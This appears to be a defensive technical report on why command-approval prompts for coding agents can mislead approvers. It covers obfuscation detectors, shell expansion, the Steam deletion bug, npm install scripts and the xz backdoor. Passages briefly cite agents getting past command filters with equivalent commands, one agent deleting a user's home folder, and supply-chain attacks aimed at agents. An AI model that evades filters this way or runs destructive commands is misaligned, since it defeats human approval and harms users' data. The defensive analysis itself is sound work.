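At one setting, the neural network detected 42 commands that the older method missed, with four extra false alarms. Fifteen of the 42 contained names in which digits and letters alternated, usually the name of the site the command downloaded from. Each name appeared only once, so the older method had no recurring three-character sequence to count, but the network could learn the alternating pattern.

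On the test set, the combined detector caught 92% of malicious commands at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, 89% at 1 in 1,000 and 72% at 1 in 10,000. The 72% figure is rather fragile because it depends on the scores of one or two clean commands. The test set had only 12,004 clean commands, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows just one false alarm.

Detection rates also fell when the malicious commands came from a different source. Those in the training data all came from the isolated machines. In checks on that data, the three-character method caught 95% of them at the strictest setting, but it caught only 66% of those the security experts had supplied. Hendler and colleagues expected a drop, since the experts may have collected commands in other ways and from malware absent from the training data.

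The 2019 detector by Hendler and colleagues analyses the longer and partly decoded code that AMSI supplies. The team's labelled data contained 5,383 malicious and 111,593 benign samples. They also used about 368,000 unlabelled scripts from the Revoke-Obfuscation collection to train the model to recognise words that appear in similar contexts. The model learned similar representations for `Invoke-WebRequest`, which fetches something from the web, and its short form `IWR`, so it could treat them alike even though the short form was rare in the labelled data.

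They trained this detector on code from May to July 2018 and tested it on code from August to October. It caught 89.4% of the malicious samples at a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. The same design without the pretrained word relationships caught 77.5%, and the neural network from 2018 caught 79.9%. An antimalware company put the new detector into production in April 2019. Like AMSI, it runs too late to help someone decide whether to approve a command.

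### Ten harmful commands in 10,000

Harmful commands may be rarer than 1 in 1,000, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 could raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, ten of them harmful. If the combined 2018 detector performed as it did on its test set, it would wrongly flag about ten harmless commands.

| False-positive rate | Harmful commands caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 harmless commands | Share of alarms that are real |
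|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 88% |

At the middle setting, the approver receives about 19 alarms, of which nine are real, and one harmful command raises no alarm. The strictest setting removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through almost three of the ten harmful commands. If only one command in 10,000 is harmful, the share of real alarms at the middle setting falls from 47% to 8%, even with the same detector.

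How much false alarms matter depends on who receives them. At the middle setting, a security team that watches eight million commands a day would get about 8,000 false alarms daily, which is unworkable. A developer whose agent runs 100 commands a day would get one every ten days.

The example probably overstates the detector's performance because it assumes that the ten harmful commands resemble the malware in the test set. Many of an agent's harmful commands are mistakes, which the detector was not trained to recognise.

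### A small language model meets real traffic

Outrata, Polak and Kopp (2024), in *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models*, saw the effect of rarity in practice. Working at Cisco, they collected about 350 million distinct commands over 20 days from around a thousand private networks. The commands started PowerShell or one of four other programs that come with Windows. At this volume, they argue, building a syntax tree for every command takes too much computation, and Revoke-Obfuscation covers only PowerShell, so they trained a language model on the text of the commands instead.

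The detector has 4.3 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind coding agents. The team first replaced details such as dates and network addresses with placeholders, then trained the detector on about 40 million unlabelled commands. A second model swapped some parts of each command for plausible alternatives, and the detector learned to identify the replacements. For the last stage of training, the team assembled 540,000 benign commands, 52,500 that they had obfuscated with two public tools, and about 1,500 obfuscated commands from real incidents. They held back a quarter of the total for testing.

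On this test set, precision and recall were both above 99.9%. The model wrongly flagged about five of 130,045 benign commands.

Outrata and colleagues then ran the detector on 24 million previously unseen commands from three days. It flagged 769, and they read every one. Of these, 38 were obfuscated and apparently malicious, 148 were obfuscated but harmless, and 583 weren't obfuscated. If only the 38 count as successes, the precision was about 5%.

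The model's results on real traffic differed from those on the test set because obfuscated commands were much rarer. About one command in 11 was obfuscated in the test set, while Outrata and colleagues estimate that about one in 300,000 was in real traffic. The model was no more prone to false alarms on real traffic. At the test-set rate of five false alarms in 130,045 commands, it would have raised about 900 in 24 million, and it raised fewer.

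They next trained the model to correct its mistakes, using about 1,700 hand-labelled samples, most of them from those three days. On four new days it flagged 91 commands: 64 were obfuscated and malicious, six were obfuscated and harmless, and 21 were not obfuscated. That is a precision of 70%, a large improvement from a fairly small amount of labelling. Nobody knows the recall on real traffic, because the team read only the commands that scored high enough. They also found samples of two well-known worms that published signatures would have missed.

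The extra training also made the model partly a detector of harm rather than obfuscation, because the team had labelled harmless obfuscated commands as ones to ignore.

### Obfuscated and harmful are different things

People often merge the two, and the word "suspicious" makes that easy. All four combinations occur:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | `date` | The command with which an agent deleted a user's home folder |
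| Obfuscated | `date` in Base64, decoded and run | An encoded command that downloads malware |

Many obfuscated commands are harmless. Hendler and colleagues found that 1,655 of the 60,098 clean commands from Microsoft's network, nearly 3%, used the `-EncodedCommand` option. In the first real-traffic test at Cisco, about four fifths of the obfuscated commands that the model flagged were harmless. Some had excessive escape characters, and others built the command out of variables. These results fit the warnings about false alarms in Splunk's and Babinski's rules.

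Malicious code can also be plain. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* reports that Revoke-Obfuscation flagged at least one line in only 25% of 830 malicious scripts. Yet Ugarte and colleagues found obfuscation in about 95% of the malicious scripts they analysed with PowerDrive. The 830 scripts include openly published security testing tools, whose authors had little reason to make them unreadable. Many of the PowerDrive scripts came from malicious Office documents, where hiding the code helps it get past antivirus software. Neither collection is a random sample of attacks, so the share of harmful commands that an obfuscation detector could catch is uncertain and could be anywhere from a minority to nearly all of them.

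The 2018 detector's errors also show that the two properties are only loosely connected. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raised seven false alarms, five of them on commands with no obfuscation. Those five used at least two options such as `-NoProfile`, which skips the user's startup script, and `-NonInteractive`, which stops PowerShell from prompting the user. Thousands of the clean commands used these options too.

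### Recent work, and the gap for Linux

Recent research has mostly moved on from obfuscation to detecting attacks in general. *Detecting Fileless Cryptojacking in PowerShell Using AST-Enhanced CodeBERT Models* (2026) combines syntax trees with CodeBERT, a language model for code, to find scripts that secretly use a computer to mine cryptocurrency. Its researchers collected 500 such scripts and added an older set of 1,770 malicious and 4,819 benign ones. Almost a third of the combined set is malicious, so precision measured on it would be a poor guide to precision on everyday commands.

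*HIDBench* (2026) tests how well large language models find signs of an intrusion in logs of computer activity. Some models suppressed alerts and others produced far too many false alarms, so more capable models have not removed the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

There is much less research on Linux shells, even though many coding agents use bash. There may be no published detector trained specifically to recognise obfuscated bash commands. Outrata and colleagues left Unix-like systems, which include Linux, for future work. *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* (2024) describes something fairly close, a model trained on command logs from a production cloud service after they were checked with a bash parser. In one version, a command's score is its similarity to the nearest malicious command in the training data. But the score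 measures how much a command looks like an intrusion, so an obfuscated but harmless command won't necessarily score highly.

The Windows detectors would probably need retraining before they were of any use here. Ordinary bash can be dense with punctuation. This line adds up the second column of a file:

```
awk '{s+=$2} END {print s}' sales.txt
```

A detector that had learned to associate symbols and one-letter names with obfuscation might well flag an ordinary agent command that contains them. Someone would have to collect and label a large set of such commands to find out.

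*ClawGuard* (2026) checks agents' commands with fixed rules that look for characters written as numeric codes, odd quotation marks, too many backslashes, `$(...)`, and `eval`, which runs text as code. If the rules rate a command's obfuscation as medium or high, the user has to approve the command before it runs. Such rules run quickly and are easy to inspect, but `$(...)` is common in ordinary shell commands, so a rule that relied on it alone would often interrupt people.

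### What a warning in the prompt would mean

An approval prompt could label a command "looks obfuscated". The approver would then decode or refuse the command whether or not it was harmful. The label would therefore be useful as long as it correctly identified commands that are hard to read, even if most of them were harmless.

The first version of the Cisco model wrongly marked 583 of 24 million commands as obfuscated, or about one in 41,000. If that rate held for agents' commands, most users would never see a false alarm. The model would also be fast enough, since it can process a million commands in two and a half minutes on a cheap graphics card. But the benefit may be modest. A person can usually see that a Base64 string is unreadable, so the label would help mainly when a command is long and the strange part is easy to miss, or when a set of rules, rather than a person, approves commands.

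A "looks malicious" label would be harder to use. It would mean that the command resembled known malware, and in the example of 10,000 commands, about half of these labels would be wrong at the middle setting. The approver would still have to work out what the command does. Agents may also trigger more false alarms than Microsoft's employees did, since a program that runs PowerShell automatically has good reasons to use options such as `-NonInteractive`. A label that included a reason would help more. Revoke-Obfuscation, for example, can report which kind of anomaly led it to flag a line, which the approver can then check.

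Neither label can show whether indirection hides a dangerous command. `./today.sh` and `make clean && make` look the same whatever the script or Makefile contains, so a detector that reads only the command's text must give safe and dangerous versions the same score.

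## How can the same command do different things on different machines?

The same command can have different effects even when it doesn't start a script. Before running anything, the shell resolves which program the first word refers to and what the other words stand for. Both depend on the machine's current state, so they may differ between a laptop and a server, or on the same laptop an hour later.

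### Which program a name refers to

Suppose an approval prompt shows a single word, `hello`. Under the POSIX standard from The Open Group (2024), the shell looks for its meaning in this order:

1. An alias. The shell replaces `hello` with the alias's text while it is still reading the line, then looks up whatever command name results.
2. A special builtin, one of a short list of commands such as `export` and `exit`.
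3. A function, which is a named block of shell code that someone defined earlier.
4. An intrinsic utility, one of another group of standard commands that includes `cd`.
5. A program in one of the folders listed in `PATH`, which the shell searches from left to right.

The shell uses the first match it finds. For 55 other names, including `source` and `history`, POSIX leaves the result unspecified, so two shells that follow it can still behave differently.

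Bash normally checks for functions before any builtin, so if someone has defined a function called `exit`, bash runs that function, while a strict POSIX shell runs the builtin. If bash can't find a command with the given name, according to GNU's *3.7.2 Command Search and Execution*, it looks for a function called `command_not_found_handle` and runs that, so even a misspelt name can run code.

This harmless example makes one word run two different programs:

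```
mkdir one two
echo 'echo "first program"'  > one/hello
echo 'echo "second program"' > two/hello
chmod +x one/hello two/hello

PATH="$PWD/one:$PWD/two:$PATH"
hello
PATH="$PWD/two:$PWD/one:$PATH"
hello
```

The first `hello` prints "first program" and the second prints "second program", because the two folders have changed places in `PATH`. An approval prompt would show `hello` both times.

Ordinary development tools rely on this behaviour. A Python virtual environment, for example, is a folder with one project's own Python and libraries. Activating it puts one of its subfolders at the front of `PATH`, so `python` then starts a different program.

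Two bash shells on one machine can also run different programs for the same command, because each stores the locations of programs it has already found. If someone installs a second `hello` in a folder that bash searches earlier, a shell that has already run the first `hello` may keep running that one, while a newly opened shell finds the new one. Aliases can differ too, because a separately started shell does not inherit them. A user who tries a command in their own terminal before approving it may therefore be testing something other than what the harness will run.

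### One name in PowerShell

According to Microsoft, PowerShell checks aliases first, then functions, then cmdlets (its built-in commands, such as `Write-Host`), and finally external programs. Windows includes `curl.exe`, a program that transfers data to and from servers, but Windows PowerShell 5.1 also defines `curl` as an alias for the cmdlet `Invoke-WebRequest`. Entering `curl` in that version therefore runs the cmdlet, which Microsoft warns accepts different parameters from the program.

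Curl's author disliked this enough to submit a four-line patch the day after Microsoft published PowerShell's source code. In *Removing the PowerShell curl alias?* (2016), he argues that the aliases for `curl` and `wget`, a similar program, help nobody. People who want the real programs get something else, and people who have never heard of them won't type the names. PowerShell 7 has neither alias. A user who noticed the change asked on a Microsoft forum, *Why is wget no longer an alias for Invoke-WebRequest?*

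The line `curl https://example.com` therefore runs the curl program in bash or PowerShell 7, but runs `Invoke-WebRequest` in Windows PowerShell 5.1. In 5.1, the effect also depends on the machine's updates. Microsoft's *PowerShell 5.1* explains that `Invoke-WebRequest` used to process pages with parts of Internet Explorer, which could run scripts in the page. Since the updates of 9 December 2025, `Invoke-WebRequest` asks for confirmation first unless the command includes certain parameters. Without those updates, a command that appears only to fetch a page could also run code from it.

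### Asking the shell what a name means

In a POSIX shell, `command -v hello` reports what `hello` would run, without running it. It prints the full path of a program found in `PATH` and the definition of an alias. manpath.be's *POSIX Programmer's Manual* explains that it prints only the name of a function or special builtin. If the output is just `hello`, the approver still doesn't know what the code does. In Bash, `type hello` prints the code if `hello` is a function. In PowerShell, `Get-Command curl` and `Get-Alias curl` give similar information about `curl`.

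These commands describe only the shell they run in. The harness may have a different `PATH` or different aliases from the user's terminal, so the harness itself should do the lookup.

An agent can also write commands that leave the shell less to look up. The Open Group specifies that `command cp` skips aliases and functions, and `/usr/bin/cp` skips the `PATH` search as well. Someone could still have replaced the file at that path, but the approver knows which file will run.

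### The same arguments, different targets

Once the approver knows which program will run, the rest of the line can still refer to different things. Each command below keeps the same text while something outside it changes:

| Text in the prompt | What else decides the effect | In one state | In another |
|---|---|---|---|
| `$DRYRUN cp mon.md backup/` | A variable | `DRYRUN` is `echo`, so the shell prints the line and copies nothing | `DRYRUN` is empty, so `cp` copies the file |
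| `wc -l *.md` | The files present | Counts the lines in two notes | Counts the lines in 300 |
| `cp mon.md ../shared/` | The working directory | Copies to a private folder | Copies to a folder that colleagues can read |
| `cp mon.md latest/` | A symbolic link | `latest` leads to `week-40` | `latest` leads to `week-41` |
| `ssh backup uptime` | A configuration file | Checks a computer at home | Checks a company server |
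| `git push` | The current branch | Uploads a draft | Uploads the version that a website publishes |

The `DRYRUN` line works because the shell expands a variable at the start of a command before it determines the command name. If the variable is empty, POSIX requires the shell to use the next word, here `cp`, as the command name. Script authors use this to offer a practice mode. An approver who doesn't know the variable's value can't tell whether the line will copy anything.

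Some expansions depend on state in a less obvious way. A tilde stands for the value of the variable `HOME`, so `~/notes` depends on a variable even though it has no dollar sign. The standard also gives the example `${x:-$(ls)}`, which inserts the value of `x` if it has one. Otherwise, it runs `ls` and inserts the output.

If a wildcard matches no files, bash normally passes the pattern itself to the program, and `set -f` turns matching off altogether. By default, `*` skips names that begin with a dot, so copying `project/*` leaves out `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords. On a machine where someone has changed that setting, the same command copies `.env` too.

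The working directory is the folder from which the shell interprets relative paths such as `../shared/`. Some harnesses keep the same working directory between commands, so a `cd` the user approved earlier can change where the current command writes. Displaying the directory helps, but the displayed path can include a symbolic link, which is a file-system entry that points to another location. `pwd -P` prints the path with its links resolved.

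Links also make small differences in a command's text matter. If `latest` is a link to a folder, deleting `latest` removes only the link, but deleting `latest/*` removes the files in the folder, because the shell follows the link when it looks for matches.

When a command depends on a configuration file or the current git branch, the shell has nothing to expand, so a fully expanded command line would still show `ssh backup uptime` or `git push`. The shell passes the word `backup` to `ssh` unchanged, and `ssh` looks in the user's settings to find which computer has that nickname. Git reads the current branch from a small file inside the project.

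Rules that match command text don't account for the machine's state. In 52 of their 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that a harness's filter contributed to file misuse because it checked the command string and not the effect. Some of those 52 are cases where an agent found a second command with the same effect as a blocked one, so the machine's state was to blame in fewer than 52.

### An empty variable: the Steam bug

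On 14 January 2015, a GitHub user called keyvin opened an issue about Steam, Valve's program for buying and playing games. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* quotes the title: "Moved ~/.local/share/steam. Ran steam. It deleted everything on system owned by user." Neowin's *Moving the Steam folder on Linux is causing users entire file systems* reports that keyvin had moved Steam's folder and tried to put a link in its place. Steam also deleted the contents of a three-terabyte external drive that held keyvin's backups, though most of the important files were also in the cloud.

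The fault was in a shell script. Steam needed to find its own folder and clear it before reinstalling. This version of the two lines is harmless because it prints the names of the files instead of deleting them:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
echo "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

In the original, the second line began with `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and everything in them without asking, and more than 340 lines separated it from the first. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, trace how the result depends on the way someone starts the script:

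| Part of the script | Started as `/opt/steam/update.sh` | Started as `update.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| `$0`, the name used to start it | `/opt/steam/update.sh` | `update.sh` |
| `${0%/*}`, which removes the last slash and what follows | `/opt/steam` | `update.sh`, since there is no slash |
| `cd`, which enters that folder | Succeeds | Fails, since `update.sh` is not a folder |
| `echo $PWD`, which runs only if `cd` succeeded | Prints `/opt/steam` | Does not run |
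| `STEAMROOT` | `/opt/steam` | Empty |
| `"$STEAMROOT/"*` | Everything in `/opt/steam` | Everything at the top of the file system |

The script continued with an empty variable after `cd` failed. File permissions protected the operating system, but `rm` could delete every file the user owned on any connected drive, as bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* explains.

The reason the variable was empty on keyvin's machine is less certain. Lazarek and colleagues show one way this could happen, which may also explain the case of a second user, who reported on GitHub that their home folder disappeared after they started `steam.sh` directly. The press mostly blamed the moved folder. Valve said that the bug had affected a "handful of users" and that it could not reproduce the problem, according to TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*.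 The company added more checks while it kept investigating.

The programmer who wrote the deletion line had some idea of the risk. GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) points out that the comment directly above it reads "# Scary!" The programmer also put quotation marks around the variable, which is good practice because they stop a path with spaces from splitting into several arguments, but they don't help when the variable is empty. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes the bug as a misunderstanding of expansion. That seems fair, because the programmer knew the line was dangerous but guarded against a different failure.

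If an agent had proposed this line, the person approving it would have had the same difficulty. The text is identical in both columns of the table, so a cautious reader could only have asked what `STEAMROOT` contained.

The command itself can check for a missing value. If the script uses `${STEAMROOT:?}`, the shell prints an error and stops the script when the variable is empty or was never set. Without the colon, `${STEAMROOT?}` stops the script only if the variable was never set. Here the script had set it to an empty value, so the deletion would have gone ahead. The common safety setting `set -u` also misses empty values. Even `${STEAMROOT:?}` accepts any value that isn't empty, including the wrong folder.

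*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives two longer repairs that differ by one character. One uses `!=` and deletes the files only if the folder is not the top of the file system, while the other uses `=` and deletes them only if the folder is the top. ShellCheck, a popular tool that searches scripts for known mistakes, suggests the `:?` form for the original line but doesn't distinguish the safe repair from the disastrous one. To catch the error, a person approving the repaired script would have to notice the missing exclamation mark.

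### A variable that contains the whole script

In Steam's case the variable supplied part of a path. A variable can also supply the code. Hendler and colleagues found this command among the malicious ones they collected for their 2018 detector:

```
IEX $env:iu7Gt
```

In the command `IEX $env:iu7Gt`, `IEX` is an alias for `Invoke-Expression`, which runs text as code. `$env:iu7Gt` is an environment variable, which a program receives from whatever started it. Malware called Kovter had stored a script in that variable. A log of the command shows only these two words, not the script.

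A harmless equivalent is easy to build:

```
$env:TODAY = 'Get-Date'
Invoke-Expression $env:TODAY
```

The second line prints the date. If another program had put different text in `TODAY`, the same line would have done something else.

An approver can see from this line that it will run code from somewhere else, even though it contains no encoded string to decode. That makes it easier to question than `./today.sh`, which looks like any other program. The approver can refuse, or enter `$env:TODAY` on its own, which prints the stored text without running it. This must be done in the same PowerShell session, or in one that inherited the same variables, because the variable may be empty in another window.

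### What can change after approval

Even an approver who looks up every name and value learns only what they were at that moment. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem: someone checks a thing, and it changes before anyone uses it. Here is a harmless case:

```
10:00   The prompt shows: git push
        Current branch: draft
10:04   In another window, the user switches to main
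10:05   The user accepts the prompt
        Git uploads main
```

The branch in the prompt was correct at 10:00 but wrong five minutes later. Here the user caused the change, but a second agent in the same folder, a program that synchronises files, or an automatic update could have caused it too. An attacker who can write to the project could do so deliberately.

The gap exists because the shell leaves its work until late. POSIX requires it to expand a simple command (one program name with its arguments) when it is about to execute it. The approver has already answered by then. Longer lines have a further gap within them:

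```
cd reports && wc -l *.md
```

The shell expands `*.md` only after `cd` succeeds, so the pattern matches files in `reports`. If the harness expanded the whole line in advance, it would list the files in the wrong folder. When a command has several lines, an earlier line can define an alias that changes how the shell reads a later one.

A short delay makes an accidental change unlikely, but a prompt may wait for hours while the user is away. A standing permission can extend the delay to weeks.

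One solution is for the harness to expand the command, show the result, and after approval run that expanded version instead of the original text. New files that match the wildcard would then be left out, and a changed variable would have no effect. But the expanded command still refers to files by path, so if someone replaces `mon.md` or turns `backup/` into a link before `cp` starts, the command acts on the replacement. The harness could look everything up again just before execution and ask for approval again if anything has changed. That would leave only a fraction of a second in which a change could go unnoticed.

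Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues explain in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* that tools which speed up shell scripts by dividing up the work in advance struggle with variables and `$(...)`, because these often depend on the current state of the shell and the files. Their system alternates between running the script and deciding what to run in parallel, so it has the real values when it needs them. A harness could do the same and ask the user to approve each simple command just before it runs. The expansions would be accurate, but a line with five commands could produce five prompts, and the user might refuse the fourth after the first three had already changed something.

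### How much would an expanded prompt help?

Most of the information in this section is cheap to collect. For the notes command from the beginning, a harness could show:

```
Command      cp $NOTES/*.md backup/
Program      /usr/bin/cp
Run from     /home/ana/work
Arguments    /home/ana/notes/mon.md
             /home/ana/notes/tue.md
             backup/  (a link to /mnt/shared/backup)
```

The original text alone would not have told Ana that her notes were going to a shared drive. The separate lines matter too. When a space in `NOTES` splits the path, an `echo` preview can print something that still looks like one path. This line prints each argument in its own brackets, so the split is visible:

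```
printf '<%s>\n' $NOTES/*.md
```

For an approver who doesn't know the shell's rules, a tool could also show each stage of the expansion. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* describes a tool that does this, built on an implementation of the shell called Smoosh.

Expanded prompts also have drawbacks. A wildcard can match thousands of files, and few people will read a list that long, so the harness would need to show a count and pick out anything unusual, such as a path outside the project. If the variable `TOKEN` holds an access key, expanding a command that sends `$TOKEN` to a server would put the key in the prompt, the harness's log, and the input of any model that approves commands. The harness should hide such values, which requires it to recognise them.

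Some parts of a command have no value until it runs. The harness can't show the result of `$(...)` without running the program inside it, and it can't reliably expand the rest of a line after a step that changes the folder. Marking these parts as unknown would be better than guessing. An approver could then ask the agent to split the line or write out the value.

The larger omission is what the program does once it starts. `git push` looks the same after expansion, so the harness would need a special rule to display the branch and the server. It could have such rules for a few dozen common programs, but an agent can run any program on the machine, and there are formal limits on predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

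The Steam bug shows both the value and the limit of expanding a command before approval. An approver who saw the deletion line expanded to `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on would almost certainly have refused. But keyvin only started Steam. An expanded prompt for `steam` would have shown where the launcher was, but not what the script would delete, because `STEAMROOT` had no value until the script was running.

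## What runs when a command starts a script, a build or an install?

Many commands that coding agents propose are like `steam` in that they specify only what runs first, and the contents of other files determine the rest.

| Command in the prompt | Where the instructions are |
|---|---|
| `make clean` | The lines under `clean` in a file called `Makefile` |
| `npm test` | A shell command saved under `test` in `package.json` |
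| `python3 setup.py install` | The Python code in `setup.py` |
| `npm install` | `package.json`, then a similar file in every package that npm downloads |
| `cargo build` | `Cargo.toml`, then the build script of every package that has one |
| `git commit` | Scripts in a folder inside `.git`, if there are any |

An approver could open the project's `Makefile` or `setup.py` before answering the prompt. `npm install` and `cargo build` are harder to check because they can also download code that isn't on the machine when the prompt appears.

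### Two Makefiles

In the `make clean && make` example from Wu and colleagues, a difference of one line is enough to make the command dangerous. These Makefiles belong to two small projects written in C, with `echo` in front of each deletion to keep it harmless:

```
# Project A
build/app: src/main.c
	mkdir -p build
	cc -o build/app src/main.c
clean:
	echo rm -rf build

# Project B
build/app: src/main.c
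	mkdir -p build
	cc -o build/app src/main.c
clean:
	echo rm -rf src .git
```

A Makefile is a list of rules. Each rule starts with a target, usually a file to create, followed by a colon and the files it depends on. The indented lines below it are shell commands. `make clean` runs the commands under `clean`, while `make` on its own uses the first rule, which here compiles `src/main.c` into a program.

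Without the `echo`, project A would lose its build folder and then compile the program again. In project B, `rm` would delete the source code and the history stored in `.git`, and exit without an error. The second `make` would then stop with an error because `src/main.c` no longer exists. Make normally prints each command it runs, so the agent could find the deletion in the output, but the history needed to restore the files would already be gone.

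Deleting `src` is ordinary cleaning in projects that generate their source code from another file. Wu and colleagues point out that the same deletion can be what the user asked for in one task and harmful in another, so an approver has to compare the Makefile with the request.

GNU make looks for `GNUmakefile`, then `makefile`, then `Makefile`, and uses the first one it finds. That file can include others or start another make in a subfolder. A stray file called `clean` can stop `make clean` from running anything, because make may treat the target as already built. Marking `clean` in the Makefile as a target that isn't a file prevents this.

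### What happens during `npm install`

npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, a program that downloads code other people have published as packages. A package that a project needs is called a dependency, and it can have dependencies of its own. Suppose Ana's project depends on a package called `chart`, which needs `colours`, which needs `fastmath`. The `package.json` file of `fastmath` contains this:

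```
"scripts": {
  "postinstall": "echo hello from fastmath"
}
```

*A Review of Attacks Against Language-Based Package Managers* (2023) divides an install into stages. For Ana's project, they look roughly like this:

1. npm works out which packages and versions it needs. The project may accept `chart` 2.1 or any later 2.x version, so the result can change when someone publishes a new one. A lockfile, which records the exact versions from an earlier install, prevents this.
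2. npm downloads the three packages and compares each with a fingerprint of its expected contents. A match shows that npm received the file that someone published, but the code in it may still be malicious.
3. npm unpacks the packages into a folder called `node_modules`.
4. npm runs any scripts that the packages have saved under `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall`. Here it runs the `echo` command from `fastmath`.
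5. npm updates the lockfile and reports how many packages it added.

Versions of npm before 12 carry out step 4 without prompting for approval. Recent ones also hide the output of these scripts by default, so Ana wouldn't see the greeting.

Ana never chose `fastmath` and may not know it exists, and the prompt doesn't mention it. Yet its script runs with her full privileges before any program has used the package, and can reach her files, the network and her environment variables, as *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) explains. The same study cites a 2018 estimate that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 others, far more than the three packages in this example.

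Install scripts have ordinary uses, such as checking for software the package needs, downloading extra files or compiling a part written in C. A package can also trigger compilation without a script. If it contains a file called `binding.gyp`, npm automatically compiles the package with a tool called node-gyp, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

### How many packages run code at install time?

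Few npm packages have install scripts. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) examined 1.49 million packages from June 2021 and found install scripts in 33,249 of them, or 2.2%. The share was 2.4% among 14,892 popular packages. The data are more than five years old, though *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* still relies on the 2.2% figure.

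An install usually involves many packages, so the chance that it runs a script is much higher than these per-package percentages. If each of 80 packages independently had a 2.2% chance of containing a script, the chance that at least one did would be about 83%. The real chance varies by project, partly because some packages with scripts are very widely used. The 362 popular ones averaged 34.6 million downloads in a year.

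Zahan and colleagues collected the records of 3,635 packages that npm had removed as malicious, and 93.9% had at least one install script. For 485 of the packages, the record contained the harmful command itself. Of these commands, 344 sent the user's data to a server, 115 downloaded and ran another program, 14 deleted files or folders, and 12 gave someone else remote control. The share with install scripts may be lower among malicious packages in general, because npm had already caught these, and install scripts are a natural place to look.

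An install script is still weak evidence that a package is malicious. The team searched the 33,249 packages for suspicious words such as `curl` and found them in 74, of which 11 were malicious and the rest harmless.

The Python package manager pip can install a package from a ready-made file called a wheel, which normally runs no code, or build it from source, which may run the package's `setup.py`. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) found that 51% of packages on PyPI, the main Python registry, used `setup.py`. About 99% of those files contained only a simple call to the standard setup function, so most of these packages had little need for an executable setup file.

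Attackers often make malicious code run during installation. In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), 68.6% of 846 malicious packages ran their malicious code during installation, 19% when a program imported them, and 12.4% later. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), which covers several registries, reports 56% during installation, 43% while a program was running, and 1% when someone ran the package's tests. One npm package contained a test command that could delete every file on the machine.

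### The axios attack

In March 2026, attackers hijacked the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a web request package with more than 100 million downloads a week. They published versions with one extra dependency, according to npm's proposal *Make install scripts opt-in*. Axios's own code did not use this dependency. The attackers added it only so that npm would run its `postinstall` script, which installed a program for controlling the machine remotely.

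Someone who checked only axios's source code would have missed the attack. The approval prompt wouldn't have revealed it either, because an agent setting up a project that used axios would have proposed the usual `npm install`. Whether that command installed a malicious version depended on when it ran and whether a lockfile held npm to an older, safe version.

Six months earlier, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud had spread through more than 500 npm packages. Its install script stole package maintainers' access tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. npm had considered this possibility years before and concluded, in *Package install scripts vulnerability*, that "the utility of having installation scripts is greater than the risk of worms".

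Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, writes that almost every worm and credential stealer to hit npm since late 2025 ran at install time. Her employer, Socket, sells protection against malicious packages, but npm's list of incidents shows a similar pattern. Zhong and colleagues write that recent attacks have targeted coding agents through compromised dependencies.

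Install scripts add risk, although some people object that the user will run the package's code anyway. npm replies that many machines never run it, such as a server that only prepares code for web browsers. If the user mistypes a package name, an install script can also do harm before they notice, and sandboxes meant for the finished application don't cover installation. The objection is stronger for coding agents, which often run a project's tests soon after installing its packages, but there is at least a chance to inspect the packages between the two steps.

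### Build scripts and git hooks

Packages can also run code when someone compiles them. In Rust, a package may include `build.rs`, a program that the build tool cargo runs before it compiles the rest of the package. Cargo also runs procedural macros, which generate code during compilation. *Install script allowlists* (2026), a comparison of several dozen package managers, explains that such code runs with `cargo test` and `cargo run` as well as `cargo build`, and that people who use a package can't switch off its build script.

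Zhong and colleagues describe a project with a malicious dependency. When the agent runs `cargo build`, the dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and alters the user's shell configuration. The prompt shows only `cargo build`. The altered configuration could later make the user's commands run different programs.

Git runs its hooks at particular moments, such as before a commit. This example adds a harmless one:

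```
printf '#!/bin/sh\necho "hello from a hook"\n' > .git/hooks/pre-commit
chmod +x .git/hooks/pre-commit
git commit -m "Fix typo"
```

The last line prints "hello from a hook" before it records the change. If the hook had failed, git would have cancelled the commit. Developers use hooks to run quick checks on their code, but a hook can run any program.

Git doesn't copy hooks when someone clones a project, so a new clone normally has no active hooks until something installs them. Tools such as Husky can install them during project setup. An ordinary `git commit` may then trigger a hook days after the command that created it. Wu and colleagues therefore instruct their model approver to look for behaviour that a command sets up for a later install, build, commit or startup.

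### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Building it from source takes two commands that developers use for a great many projects:

```
./configure
make
```

In early 2024, these commands could produce a library with a backdoor. A contributor who had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer had hidden malicious code in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils. The code was in files that looked like test data, and an altered build step added it to the library on certain Linux systems. The backdoor could let the attacker run commands through the SSH server, which accepts remote logins.

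Part of the altered build step was only in the archives that Linux distributions downloaded to build xz, not in the public repository. A careful reader of the repository would therefore not have seen everything that ran.

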